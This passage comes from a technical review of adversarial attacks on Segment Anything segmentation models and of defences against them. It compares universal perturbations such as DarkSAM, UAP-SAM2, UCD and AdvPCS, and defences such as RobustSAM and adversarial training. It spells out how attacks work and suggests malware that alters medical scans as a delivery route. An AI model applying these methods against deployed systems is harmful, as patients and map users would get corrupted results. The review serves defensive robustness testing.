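| LoRA (ViT-B) | No test | No test | No test | Dice 81.9 → 5.2 |
| Whole encoder retrained (ViT-B) | No test | No test | Recall 67.9 → 20.0 | No test |

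Only five of the table's sixteen cells are filled, and they don't support a ranking of the adaptations. Grounded SAM, which uses the unchanged encoder, lost 44% of its score, while the road model lost 70% and the CT model lost 94%. Ranking by these losses would make the unchanged encoder look safer than LoRA or full retraining, which makes little sense because an attacker can download that encoder's exact weights.

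A better explanation is that Grounded SAM gets its boxes from a separate detector, which VeSCA didn't target. Many of the boxes probably stayed usable, and a box limits how wrong a mask can be. It is also unclear exactly which system Qin and colleagues tested. They cite HQ-SAM, a modified version of SAM, as its source, and the system's clean score of 51.3 is higher than the 48.7 published for Grounded SAM.

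Comparisons between the other rows have similar problems. The LoRA model differs from the adapter models in its images, task and encoder size, and *DarkLLM* (2026) confirms that a change of encoder weakens transfer. The LoRA model and the road model share the ViT-B encoder, but they do different tasks (segmenting organs and finding roads), and no study attacked both. Qin and colleagues did not attack a LoRA model, and Xia and colleagues did not attack a fully retrained one. Qin and colleagues also describe their surrogate only as the open-sourced SAM encoder, so it may have been the same size as some victims' encoders but not others.

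The models are scored differently, so the standard attack's damage is given here as a share of UMI-GRAT's damage on the same model. That share is more than 90% for camouflage, 75% for roads, 54% for CT scans, 50% for Grounded SAM and 18% for shadows. The highest and lowest shares both come from adapter models, so the adaptation method alone can't determine whether the standard attack works.

### Distance from natural photographs

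Only the camouflage and shadow models allow a fairly clean comparison. Xia and colleagues suggested that simple attacks work better on the camouflage model because its images and task are closer to SAM's own, and Qin and colleagues later found the same pattern.

The experiment with 40 training images supports this explanation more directly. Steering the altered images towards SAM's training data nearly doubled the damage to the shadow model, which suggests that unfamiliarity had been protecting it. That protection is weak, because Meta published SAM's training images and an attacker can get 40 of them for free.

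A developer working with CT scans or satellite images should therefore expect some protection from crude attacks but little from an informed attacker. How these effects combine with the adaptation method is unknown. Testing adapters on CT scans, or LoRA on ordinary photographs, would help separate the effects of image type and adaptation method.

### The same encoder adapted in different ways

Studies of other vision encoders adapt one public encoder in several ways and attack each adapted model, which allows a comparison between adaptation methods that the SAM studies don't allow.

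The simplest adaptation uses the public encoder unchanged. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) attacks systems built on two public encoders, CLIP and DINOv2. The perturbation changes both the encoder's output and its attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch draws on every other patch. The attack uses no labels and doesn't need to know the task.

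An attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255 lowered the average IoU of a segmentation system built on DINOv2 from 0.420 to 0.008. Disturbing only the attention was equally effective, while disturbing only the output lowered the IoU to 0.026. In classification and image search, disturbing the output was more effective than disturbing the attention. Silva and colleagues suggest that segmentation depends more than those tasks do on how parts of an image relate to one another.

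In a search task, an attack computed on a CLIP model pushed the correct caption out of first place for 99% of images on that model, but for only 2% to 6% on three models with other encoders. A system that adds a new decoder to SAM's encoder without changing the encoder's weights should therefore be highly exposed to attacks computed on SAM, even if the decoder is secret.

In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared three adaptation methods: full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer (a type of adapter). They used each method to adapt vision transformers to ten image classification datasets. Other groups had pretrained these transformers with AugReg, MAE or DINO.

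The DTA attack looks for the layers where the public encoder is easiest to disturb. It starts by attacking the first layer for three steps. If the altered features are still too similar to the clean ones, it attacks the middle and late layers together, picks the four that changed most, and focuses on those for 20 steps. The most vulnerable layers were early in the MAE encoder, in the middle of the DINO encoder, and late in the AugReg encoder.

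The table gives the percentage of test images that the adapted models got wrong under attack. The NRDM attack disturbs one fixed layer, and the PAP attack adds the same perturbation to every image.

| Attack | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | 93.1 | 95.2 | 95.3 |
| NRDM | 82.5 | 85.8 | 92.5 |
| PAP | 50.7 | 63.2 | 66.5 |

The fully fine-tuned models resisted all three attacks best, but the gap is small for DTA, partly because DTA had almost no room to raise the error rate further. Several of the datasets have ten classes, so random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time. The gap is clearer for PAP, which is a weaker attack.

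The averages also combine encoders with very different results. When the task was to read house numbers, DTA made the adapted DINO models fail on 37% of images after full fine-tuning, 78% after LoRA and 90% after AdaptFormer. For the MAE encoder, the adaptation method hardly mattered, with average error rates between 94.8% and 95.6%. Meta started the original SAM's encoder from MAE weights, so full fine-tuning may not protect models built on SAM. This is weak evidence, though, because Meta then trained the encoder on a billion masks.

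In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) reached a very different conclusion about full fine-tuning. They adapted three public encoders to the ImageNet classification dataset, attacked them with perturbations computed on the original weights, and measured accuracy on ten easily recognised classes.

| Encoder | Accuracy under attack, not fine-tuned (%) | After LoRA (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) |
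|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2 | 10.4 | 92.4 |
| MAE | 6.2 | 15.6 | 87.3 |
| MSN | 9.9 | 14.0 | 84.5 |

Both studies found that LoRA gives little protection, but their results for full fine-tuning differ widely. Fully fine-tuned MAE models got about 95% of images wrong in one study and 13% in the other.

Pulfer and colleagues used a weaker attack, which may explain part of the gap. Their budget of 8/255 was only slightly below the 10/255 that Zheng, Ma and colleagues used, but they also limited the total distortion, to a typical change of about 2.5 per pixel value. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the encoder's output instead of searching for its weakest layers. Their models also probably changed more during fine-tuning, because ImageNet has over a million training images, far more than the datasets in the other study. Neither study varied these factors one at a time.

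*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) fits the idea that a model inherits more weakness when fine-tuning changes its weights less. The attack still worked after the user had fine-tuned the encoder on STL10, a fairly small image dataset. The paper's explanation is that the pretrained weights were already close to their final values and barely moved. SAM-Road's low learning rate would also have limited how far its weights moved.

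Results for language and vision-language models vary. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that fine-tuned models can inherit weaknesses from a public base, while *Snare* (2026) and *VEAttack* (2025) report that adaptation can greatly weaken the transfer of attacks from the base.

### Is LoRA more fragile in general?

A LoRA model might do badly under attack because it inherits SAM's weaknesses, or because it copes badly with any disturbance. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the second possibility in *MedFM-Robust*, using two medical versions of SAM, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. They fine-tuned each in several ways and tested it on images degraded by blur, noise and faults typical of medical equipment, rather than by changes computed to fool a model.

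Models adapted with LoRA lost 0.048 IoU on average, compared with 0.025 after full fine-tuning and 0.029 when only the decoder was trained. Most of the gap came from SAM-Med2D. Under general faults such as blur and noise, SAM-Med2D lost 0.051 with LoRA, 0.029 with adapters and 0.019 with full fine-tuning. MedSAM lost nearly the same amount with LoRA (0.025) as with full fine-tuning (0.021).

General fragility may account for some of the damage to the LoRA model for CT scans, but probably not much. Image faults lowered the medical models' IoU by a few hundredths, while the UMI-GRAT attack removed almost all of the CT model's score. A developer using LoRA still has a good reason to run the random-noise test alongside any attack.

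### Estimating exposure before testing

If a model uses SAM's encoder unchanged, or tunes it with adapters or LoRA, it is safest to assume that an attacker with the public SAM weights can do nearly as much harm as one with the model's private weights. Merging LoRA's matrices into the encoder doesn't reduce this risk, because the model's outputs and gradients stay the same.

For a fully retrained encoder, the developer can estimate how much weakness it inherited from how much it changed. A low learning rate, a small dataset and a short training run all suggest that it stayed close to SAM. The developer can check this more directly by running the same clean images through the public and adapted encoders and comparing their features. If the features are similar, the adapted model has probably inherited most of the weakness. If they differ a lot, transfer is less likely, but the developer still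 needs to test for it, because two encoders can produce different features for clean images and still share a weakness.

Full retraining needn't reduce accuracy if there is enough data. In tests by Cui and colleagues, it gave the best scores on clean images and the smallest average loss on degraded ones. A developer with only a few dozen scans may not have that option, and extensive training on so little data could produce a model that works badly even without an attack.

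A larger encoder may also help a little. When Zheng, Ma and colleagues attacked fully fine-tuned models of different sizes, DTA's success rate was 93% on the smallest and 75% on the largest. The middle model's scores here don't match its scores in their main results, so the trend needs confirming.

A developer could also use a SAM variant with a different encoder. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* tested perturbations computed on ViT-B against several variants, and the lightweight MobileSAM kept more of its accuracy than most. Switching to MobileSAM would help against an attacker who assumes the developer used Meta's encoder, but its weights are public too, so an attacker who knows about the switch can compute perturbations on MobileSAM instead.

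A developer with enough computing time could run the comparison missing from the SAM studies. They would adapt one SAM checkpoint to one dataset in all four ways, with the same type of decoder each time, and attack every version with the same perturbations and the same random noise. The result would apply only to that dataset, but that is the one that matters to a developer choosing how to build a model for it.

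## Testing one perturbation across images, prompts, video and SAM versions

UMI-GRAT and VeSCA compute a new perturbation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker computes once and then adds to any image:

maximise the average of L(f(x, t), f(x + δ, t)) over many images x and prompts t, where no value in δ exceeds ε in size

A universal perturbation is harder to find than one for a single image, because the same pixel changes have to work on images of a street, a dog and a plate of food. At the same perturbation budget, it will usually do less damage to an image than a perturbation computed for that image.

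A stored pattern is easy for an attacker to use. Whoever adds it needs no GPU, no copy of SAM and no knowledge of gradients, so one skilled person can supply many unskilled ones. It is also fast enough for live video. At 30 frames per second, a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. UMI-GRAT took 360 milliseconds per image, so about ten more frames would arrive while it processed one, whereas adding a stored pattern takes one addition per pixel value. In the hospital example, malware on the machine that converts scans could add the pattern to every slice that passes through. However, every altered file contains the same pattern, which a defender can search for.

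### From SAM to SAM 2

In *DarkSAM* (2024), Zhou, Song and colleagues used 100 images to compute a universal perturbation for the original SAM, changing each pixel value by at most 10/255. For each image, they gave SAM ten random prompts and merged the resulting masks. They then looked for a pattern that turned the merged area into background and the rest into foreground, and that also disturbed the image's fine texture. On images from SAM's training collection, the average IoU fell from 77.2 to 0.1 for a single click and from 89.4 to 5.2 for a box.

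The same method did much less harm to SAM 2. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it on two video datasets, where it cut the original SAM's score by 98% but SAM 2's by only 22%. They attribute the difference to two features of SAM 2's design. SAM 2 reuses the user's first-frame prompt on every later frame, so it keeps getting correct guidance about which object to follow. It also stores features from recent frames, so if one altered frame follows several clean ones, the features from the clean frames help it find the object.

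To check the role of the prompt, the researchers computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame of a video and added it to all later frames. SAM 2 still followed the object fairly well, even when they raised the perturbation limit to 32/255. To check the role of memory, they altered a single frame in the middle of a video, which had little effect, and then the frames before it, whose features fill the memory. Altering those earlier frames noticeably damaged the mask on the current frame.

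Memory can't be the whole explanation, though. When the researchers tested still images from the same videos, which have no earlier frames to remember, DarkSAM recomputed for the smallest SAM 2 still left the average IoU between 53 and 64. Zhou and colleagues accept that SAM 2's different encoder and more varied training data may have made it more robust than the original SAM. The first-frame result may also reflect a weakness in DarkSAM, since Gebremedhin and colleagues did mislead SAM 2 by altering only the prompted frame.

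### UAP-SAM2

Zhou and colleagues designed UAP-SAM2 to overcome both the stored prompt and the memory. To avoid depending on any particular prompt, the method divides each training frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each. It then adjusts the pattern toward three goals at once:

- In the decoder's output, pixels on the object should look like background, and background pixels should stay that way.
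- In the encoder's features, the altered frame should move away from the clean frame and toward frames from unrelated videos.
- In the memory, the features of consecutive altered frames should differ, although consecutive video frames normally look almost the same.

The memory goal produces what the researchers call an avalanche effect. As the video plays, the features of the altered frames become less similar to those of their neighbours and the first frame, so the stored guidance becomes less useful.

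The printed formulas for the feature and memory goals have the wrong sign. Minimising them along with the decoder term would pull the features together instead of pushing them apart, so anyone reimplementing the attack should work from the released code.

With click prompts and a perturbation limit of 10/255, UAP-SAM2 lowered the average IoU on video to 37.7 for the smallest SAM 2, 38.1 for the next size up and 49.0 for the smallest SAM 2.1. SAM 2 averaged above 76 on clean images and videos, so the attack removed roughly half of its score. DarkSAM had removed nearly all of the original SAM's score.

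The comparison with other attacks suggests that the memory goal helped. The table shows the average IoU of the smallest SAM 2 model with click prompts, where a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Best earlier attack, video | UAP-SAM2, video | Best earlier attack, still images | UAP-SAM2, still images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 42.6 | 37.0 | 50.1 | 27.5 |
| DAVIS | 52.3 | 42.5 | 48.6 | 48.5 |
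| MOSE | 50.8 | 33.7 | 53.5 | 50.1 |

On DAVIS and MOSE, UAP-SAM2 was clearly better than competing attacks on video but only slightly better on still images. The YouTube-VOS results don't fit this pattern. The comparison leaves out UMI-GRAT, which was already available.

A pattern computed on the smallest SAM 2 model also worked on Sam2Long, which changes how SAM 2 uses its memory in long videos without retraining the model. Giving SAM 2 more clicks on the object reduced the damage slightly.

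### The presence score in SAM 3

SAM 3 takes text prompts, which created a new way for a mask to disappear. Given the phrase "yellow school bus", the model proposes up to 200 candidate objects. Each candidate gets its own score, which estimates how well it matches the phrase on the assumption that the image contains a yellow school bus somewhere. A separate presence score estimates whether that assumption is true. The final score is the product of the two:

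final score = candidate's own score × presence score

Carion and colleagues separated the two judgments because each depends on different information. Deciding whether an image contains a school bus may require looking at the whole scene, while locating the bus depends on details in one area. Separating the judgments also reduces false detections.

Software then drops every candidate whose final score is below a threshold, such as 0.5. Here is the same candidate with two presence scores:

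| Candidate's own score | Presence score | Final score | Result at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.855 | Kept |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | Dropped |

The candidate and its outline are identical in both rows. A candidate that scores 0.9 needs a presence score of at least 0.56 to survive. If the presence score falls below 0.5, no candidate survives, because candidate scores can't exceed 1. All the candidates share one presence score, so an attacker who lowers it can remove every bus in the image.

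SAM 3 sometimes fails to detect something that is in the image even without an attack. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) reports that for concepts such as camouflaged objects and edges, the model can locate the concept, but a low presence score suppresses the detections. An empty result is therefore not good evidence that someone has altered the image.

When a user clicks on an object or draws a box around it in a single frame, SAM 3 sets the presence score to 1, since the user has already indicated that the object is there. An attack that worked only by lowering that score would not work on those prompts.

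### A universal perturbation for SAM 3

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues described Universal Concept Disruption (UCD), a universal perturbation for text-prompted SAM 3. They computed it from 100 images, each with up to four phrases naming things in the picture. They optimized it to lower the final scores of the best candidates, shrink their masks, move the masks away from their clean-image positions, and push the encoder's features away from their clean values. They went through the images once, updating the perturbation twice per image, with a budget of 8/255.

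In tests on 100 images from each of five datasets, with the sampling repeated three times, the pattern lowered the average precision (AP) of SAM 3's masks from 59.4 to 18.7. The last two columns of the table give results for the same pattern applied to SAM 3.1 without being recomputed.

| Dataset | SAM 3, clean | SAM 3, attacked | SAM 3.1, clean | SAM 3.1, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SACo-Gold | 65.7 | 18.7 | 59.9 | 14.4 |
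| LVIS | 64.0 | 30.5 | 51.1 | 22.2 |
| RefCOCO | 57.3 | 13.8 | 32.9 | 11.2 |
| PhraseCut | 34.3 | 9.4 | 26.1 | 7.4 |
| OpenImages | 75.9 | 21.2 | 58.8 | 13.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 18.7 | 45.8 | 13.7 |

The cgF1 score, which also counts mistakes about whether a concept is present, fell from 50.3 to 20.5 on SAM 3.

Wang and colleagues compared UCD with older attacks, though not with random noise. A DarkSAM pattern with the same perturbation budget left SAM 3's AP at 59.5, slightly above the clean score. Changing an image's pixels by this amount is therefore not enough to make SAM 3 fail, and UCD's effect must come from its particular pattern.

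Training with more varied phrases made the attack much stronger. With one phrase per training image, the attack lowered AP only to 46.0. With four phrases shuffled among the images, so that most no longer described the right picture, AP still fell to 27.7. Replacing the phrases with a grid of clicks gave 26.4 or 27.9, depending on the grid's density. An attacker could therefore do serious damage with carelessly labelled images.

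It is less clear how much the presence score contributed. A version of the attack that targeted only the presence score barely worked, leaving AP at 57.3, while one that targeted only the candidates' own scores lowered it to 37.5. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack has to target the product of the two. But their universal adaptation of UMI-GRAT lowered AP to 21.8 without using phrases or scores. UMI-GRAT attacks only the encoder's features, and removing UCD's feature term weakened that attack more than removing any other term. If the two single-score versions kept the feature term, it is hard to see why they did so much worse than UMI-GRAT. If they left it out, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

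Most likely, SAM 3's main weakness is in its shared image features, as it was in the original SAM, and attacking the new scoring system adds a little. UCD beat UMI-GRAT by only 3 points, so an attacker with a copy of SAM 3 and UMI-GRAT, a two-year-old method, could have done nearly as well.

The budget made a large difference. At 4/255, UCD lowered AP only to 56.7, while at 16/255 it lowered AP to 5.8.

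### Upgrading to SAM 3.1

The UCD attack cut SAM 3's average AP by 69% and SAM 3.1's by 70%, so upgrading to SAM 3.1 would not have protected users from it. Meta never presented SAM 3.1 as a security fix, and there is no reason to expect its faster video tracking to change how it handles altered images.

Wang and colleagues call this a black-box test because they didn't use SAM 3.1's gradients. But an attacker can download SAM 3.1 and compute a pattern directly on it, so the result matters more for patterns already in circulation. If someone had published the SAM 3 pattern or built it into malware, it would have kept working after the upgrade without any changes.

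SAM 3.1's clean AP was nearly 14 points below SAM 3's in these tests, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the gap. Its clean cgF1 was slightly higher than SAM 3's, at 51.7, so the lower AP doesn't show that SAM 3.1 is worse overall. The attack lowered its cgF1 to 20.2, almost the same as for SAM 3.

### Carrying errors into clean video

An attacker may be able to alter only part of a video, for example by interrupting a camera feed for a few seconds. To test whether the damage would outlast the interruption, Wang and colleagues added the UCD pattern computed on still images to the first frames of 15-frame clips, then scored SAM 3 only on the clean frames that followed. They used 50 videos and 200 video-phrase pairs.

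| Altered frames | Clean frames scored | AP without attack | AP after attack | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1 | 14 | 47.45 | 43.45 | 4.00 |
| First 7 | 8 | 48.26 | 42.95 | 5.31 |
| First 14 | 1 | 53.94 | 43.58 | 10.36 |

The damage carried over to later, unaltered frames, but it was much smaller there than on the altered ones. Altering one frame reduced AP on the next 14 by 8%, and altering 14 frames reduced AP on the next one by 19%. Part of the increase may come from the choice of frames, because the test with 14 altered frames scored only the frame immediately after them.

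SAM 3's design probably limits the carry-over. Its tracker uses a memory like SAM 2's, but a detector also searches every frame for objects that match the phrase, without using that memory. Once the frames are clean again, the detector can find objects that the tracker has lost.

The 15-frame clips were too short to test another safeguard. According to Carion and colleagues, SAM 3 by default compares its tracks with its detections every 16 frames and restarts a track from the detector's mask if both are confident and overlap closely. In a longer video, the error might fade, or it might persist because the track has drifted too far to qualify for a restart.

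### One pattern for text, clicks and boxes

In September 2026, *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* described AdvPCS, an attack meant to work on SAM 3 whichever type of prompt the user chooses. The paper's lead author, Ziqi Zhou, also led the work on DarkSAM and UAP-SAM2.

AdvPCS concentrates on the prompts that are hardest to defeat. For text, a language model rewrites the phrase in several ways. For clicks, the attack tries points at the left, centre and right of the object. For boxes, it tries the normal size and versions enlarged by 15% and 30%. It keeps the prompt with the highest detection score from each group, on the reasoning that a pattern that defeats that prompt will probably defeat the rest.

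The attack then pushes the presence score and the candidates' scores down toward 1%. When it lowers the candidates' scores, it gives boxes five times as much weight as text or clicks, because boxes resisted the attack most. A further term compares how the tracker's memory changes from one frame to the next in the clean and altered videos, and pushes those changes in different directions.

The researchers computed the pattern on 100 videos of 15 frames each from SA-Co, Meta's dataset for SAM 3, going through them 15 times with a budget of 10/255. With text prompts on SA-Co videos, the average IoU fell as follows:

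| Model | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 68.5 | 0.0 |
| SAM 3.1 | 68.7 | 1.3 |
| EfficientSAM3, a smaller model trained to imitate SAM 3 | 73.5 | 12.5 |
| Average | 70.2 | 4.6 |

These results seem to come from a separate pattern for each model, so the figure for SAM 3.1 doesn't measure transfer the way UCD's does. In another experiment, patterns made for one model still did damage when applied to another.

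Clicks and boxes gave the user some protection on video. Across three other video datasets, the attack lowered SAM 3's average IoU from 74.7 to 7.5 with one click and from 83.9 to 35.3 with a box. With five clicks, the average under attack was 19.7. All three scores under attack are too low for most uses. Boxes gave little protection on still images, where the average IoU under attack was about 5.

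The failures with clicks also show that the presence score isn't the only weak point. SAM 3 normally fixes that score at 1 on the frame the user clicks. If the researchers kept that setting, the attack must have caused the failures on that frame in another way, most likely through the image features.

### Why the two SAM 3 studies disagree

UAP-SAM2 hardly affects SAM 3 in the UCD study but is the second-best attack in the AdvPCS study. Both groups recomputed the perturbation on SAM 3, so neither result depends on transfer from SAM 2.

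| | UCD study | AdvPCS study |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget | 8/255 | 10/255 |
| Training material | 100 still images | 1,500 frames from 100 videos |
| Times through the material | 1, with two updates per image | 15 |
| Prompts in the test | Text | Text, clicks and boxes |
| Score | Average precision of masks | Average IoU |
| SAM 3 under UAP-SAM2 | 59.4 → 56.8 | Video: 77.7 → 29.8. Still images: 81.7 → 11.6 |
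| SAM 3 under the study's own attack | 59.4 → 18.7 | Video: 77.7 → 18.3. Still images: 81.7 → 2.5 |

The difference in metrics can't explain the disagreement. With text prompts on SA-Co videos, the AdvPCS study found that UAP-SAM2 lowered the average IoU to 1.2. At that level almost no mask overlaps its object, so average precision would also be close to zero.

The perturbation budget probably explains some of the difference. UCD went from nearly harmless at 4/255 to very damaging at 8/255, and another attack could plausibly do the same between 8/255 and 10/255.

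The amount of training is a more convincing explanation. The UCD study gave every attack 200 updates. The AdvPCS study allowed at least 1,500, and about 22,500 if it updated the pattern after every frame. When Zhou and colleagues introduced UAP-SAM2, they found that its results levelled off only after ten rounds of training. One pass through 100 images may have been too little training for UAP-SAM2.

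UAP-SAM2 was also at a disadvantage on still images because its memory goal needs consecutive frames, but this can't be the main reason for its weak result in the UCD study. The region-level attack from 2024 has no memory goal, and it also barely affected SAM 3 in that study, where AP fell only to 58.5. In the AdvPCS study, the same attack lowered the average IoU to 40.0 on video and 23.0 on still images. Since two unrelated attacks both failed in the UCD study and succeeded in the AdvPCS study, the test conditions are a more likely cause than the design of either attack.

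More training doesn't rescue every old method. DarkSAM was weak in both studies, leaving SAM 3's average IoU above 70 in the AdvPCS tests.

Each group gave all the attacks in its comparison the same budget and training, but this favours whichever attack suits those conditions. UCD works after 200 updates, so a short training schedule suits it. Settling the question would require running UAP-SAM2 on SAM 3 at both budgets and both training lengths, on the same test images and reporting both scores.

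The AdvPCS ranking also leaves out UMI-GRAT, which the study cites but did not test, so "second-best" means second among the six attacks in that study. UMI-GRAT was by far the strongest of the attacks compared with UCD, at 21.8 against 47.5 for the next best. The UCD and AdvPCS studies did not test each other's attacks, so nobody knows whether UCD, AdvPCS or a well-trained UMI-GRAT does the most harm to SAM 3.

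The UCD study found that universal perturbations at 4/255 had little effect on SAM 3, probably because its attack was lightly trained. The AdvPCS study reports large drops at 4/255 for all three types of prompt, and UAP-SAM2 also did substantial damage to SAM 2 at that budget, so developers shouldn't treat 4/255 as a safe limit.

### Public variants and private adaptations

All four universal attacks target models that anyone can download. DarkSAM attacked the original SAM and two modified versions, HQ-SAM and PerSAM. UAP-SAM2 attacked versions of SAM 2, and the two newest attacks targeted SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3. All of these are still general-purpose models that outline whatever the user asks for. None of the studies computed a universal perturbation on public SAM and tested it on a private model with a new task and a new decoder. Xia and colleagues and Qin and colleagues did run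 that kind of test, but with perturbations computed for each image. The closest experiment with a universal perturbation is a defence test in the UCD study, which fine-tuned SAM 3's detection layers but left the encoder unchanged.

The evidence on SAM 3 therefore applies most directly to someone who runs it, or SAM 3.1, unchanged. A fine-tuned model that still takes text prompts and uses SAM 3's encoder has both the presence score and the features that UCD attacks. If a developer keeps only the encoder and trains a new decoder, the model has no presence score to attack. UMI-GRAT attacks only the features and was almost as effective as UCD, which suggests that this model would still be exposed.

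Fine-tuning may weaken a universal perturbation more than one computed for a single image. In tests by Zheng, Ma and colleagues, the attack that reused one perturbation across images fooled adapted models much less often than the strongest image-by-image attack. Those models were classifiers, so the results are only a rough guide to SAM 3.

The attacks may also be weaker on real files. All four studies resized the images to the model's input size, 1,008 or 1,024 pixels on each side, before applying patterns computed at that size. An attacker who alters a file before it reaches the model would have to fit the pattern to the file's dimensions, and the model's resizing would then blur it. A CT slice is often 512 pixels wide, so each of its pixels would cover about four pixels of SAM 3's input, and the pattern would lose any finer detail. A mapping service that cuts every image into tiles of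 one size is an easier target, because the attacker can compute the pattern for that size.

A developer with a model built on SAM 3 can measure all of this by including a universal perturbation in the same tests as UMI-GRAT. They would train the perturbation on public SAM 3 until the damage stops increasing, then reuse it on every test file. They could start from the released code for AdvPCS or from a universal version of UMI-GRAT. Researchers without a private model could run the same test on the 12 fine-tuned versions listed on Meta's SAM 3.1 page.

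## Making an adapted model harder to attack, and checking that it worked

A developer whose model fails these tests can add defences in five places: the base encoder, the fine-tuning, the input image, the output mask, and the system around the model. Researchers have tried the first four. On SAM itself, none of the defences described here restored accuracy under attack to near its normal level, and several reduced accuracy on clean images by more than the attack they were meant to stop had reduced it.

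Developers should test a defence against both fixed and adaptive attacks. A fixed attack uses perturbations computed before the defence was added, while an adaptive attack recomputes them with knowledge of the defence. If the adapted model is private, a fixed attack computed on public SAM is roughly what an outsider could manage without knowing the defence. The developer still needs the adaptive test, because an outsider who learns which defence was used may be able to apply it to public SAM and compute perturbations on the result.

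### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training means training a model on altered images together with the correct answers. With θ for the model's weights and y for the correct mask, the developer's problem is:

choose θ to minimise the average, over training images, of the largest L(f(x + δ), y) for any δ within the budget

The inner part is the attacker's problem described earlier. The developer solves it approximately with a few gradient steps, updates the weights, and then has to find new perturbations, because the old ones were computed for the old weights.

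An ordinary training step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. Ten attack steps add ten more of each, so training takes about eleven times as long, and a two-hour fine-tuning run takes about 22 hours. Most people who adapt SAM couldn't afford to repeat its original training run, even without the attack steps. Training only a new decoder still requires running the encoder at every attack step, because the image changes each time. In ordinary decoder training, a developer can compute each image's features once and reuse them.

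Adversarial training can also damage the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* that applying it directly to CLIP, a model that matches images to text, may make it overfit and lose some of its ability to handle new tasks.

*ASAM* (Li, Xiao and Tang, 2024) uses "adversarial tuning" to improve SAM. Despite the name, this may not make the model harder to attack, because a model can get better at segmenting ordinary images without getting better at resisting perturbations. A developer would need to see ASAM's scores under attack before relying on it for security.

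### Robust SAM

Long, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust SAM*, tried to reduce both costs by training only 512 numbers. (Their model, RobustSAM, shares its name with a 2024 model for degraded images.) They chose the convolutional layers at the end of the image encoder, which hold about 600,000 of SAM's 93.7 million weights, and rewrote each layer's weight matrix as a product of three:

W = U × P × Vᵀ

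P is zero except along its diagonal, where each number, called a singular value, sets how strongly the layer passes on one pattern in its input. RobustSAM's training changes these values but keeps U and V fixed, so the layer can strengthen or weaken patterns but can't learn new ones. If a perturbation acts mainly through a pattern with a singular value of 2, lowering the value to 0.5 removes three quarters of the perturbation's effect. This also weakens any useful signal in that pattern by the same proportion.

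The training images came from the PASCAL VOC dataset, altered by an attack that Long and colleagues designed to work against both click and box prompts, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The attack sets each channel of the encoder's features to zero in turn to find the channels that matter most for both kinds of prompt, then pushes those channels towards negative values. Training ran at 11.5 images per second, compared with 3.3 when all of SAM's weights were trainable.

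The table gives average IoU, out of 100, for the original SAM and then for RobustSAM.

| Dataset | Under the cross-prompt attack | Clean images, box | Clean images, click |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 → 35.0 | 87.1 → 80.9 | 53.5 → 71.3 |
| COCO | 5.9 → 29.6 | 78.8 → 64.2 | 38.1 → 54.8 |
| SA-1B (SAM's training images) | 8.1 → 36.0 | 94.0 → 74.0 | 32.0 → 28.7 |

RobustSAM did much better than SAM under attack, but its IoU of 30 to 36 is still too low for most uses. The attack's perturbation limit was 16/255, twice the 8/255 common in other studies, so RobustSAM might do better against weaker perturbations.

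RobustSAM's results on clean images were mixed. With a box on SA-1B, it lost 20 points. Long and colleagues describe the defence as preserving SAM's original performance as far as possible, which is fair compared with the alternatives they tried. On the same test, a LoRA version trained on the same altered images scored 58.0, and a version that retrained nearly all the weights scored 8.6. RobustSAM's higher click scores on VOC and COCO probably have little to do with security. Training on VOC masks may have taught the model to choose the whole object when a click is ambiguous.

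Long and colleagues describe testing RobustSAM on sets of altered images, but they don't describe recomputing the attack against RobustSAM itself. Gebremedhin and colleagues later ran a harder test, in which they applied the method to SAM 2.1 and recomputed their own video attack against the defended model. Without the defence, tracking quality, scored from 0 to 1, was 0.836 on clean video and 0.420 under attack. The defence raised the score under attack to 0.515, recovering 23% of the loss. The model, the attack and the budget all differ from those in the original study, so recomputing the attack may not be the reason for the smaller benefit. Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't expect the gains in the table to carry over to another version of SAM.

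### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

A developer who plans to retrain the encoder anyway could build the defence into that training. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) studied an attacker who has the public encoder but doesn't know the new task, as is usual for an adapted SAM. Their experiments used ResNet18, a much smaller network than SAM's encoder, and tested image classification rather than segmentation.

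The first defences tested were ones that need less computation. After adversarial training of only the final classification layer, two recent attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average, because the attacker had the exact weights of the rest of the network. Distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate the old one, did no better. Pruning weakened the attacks only slightly until it had removed at least 60% of the weights, and by then accuracy on clean images had fallen by nearly 30%.

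Pruning was even less useful on SAM 3. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (*AdvPCS*) reports that removing up to 60% of the weights lowered average IoU on clean video from about 70 to below 5. Under attack, IoU stayed near zero at every pruning level.

Gen-AF, the defence proposed by Zhou, Li and colleagues, has two stages. The first trains the model on altered images, with a very low learning rate for the encoder and a higher one for the new classifier. An extra loss term keeps the distances between images in feature space similar whether the images are clean or altered, to preserve what the encoder has already learned. The second stage measures how much each layer contributes to robustness by disturbing one layer's weights at a time. It then freezes all but the 20% of layers that contribute least, and trains those on clean images to regain accuracy.

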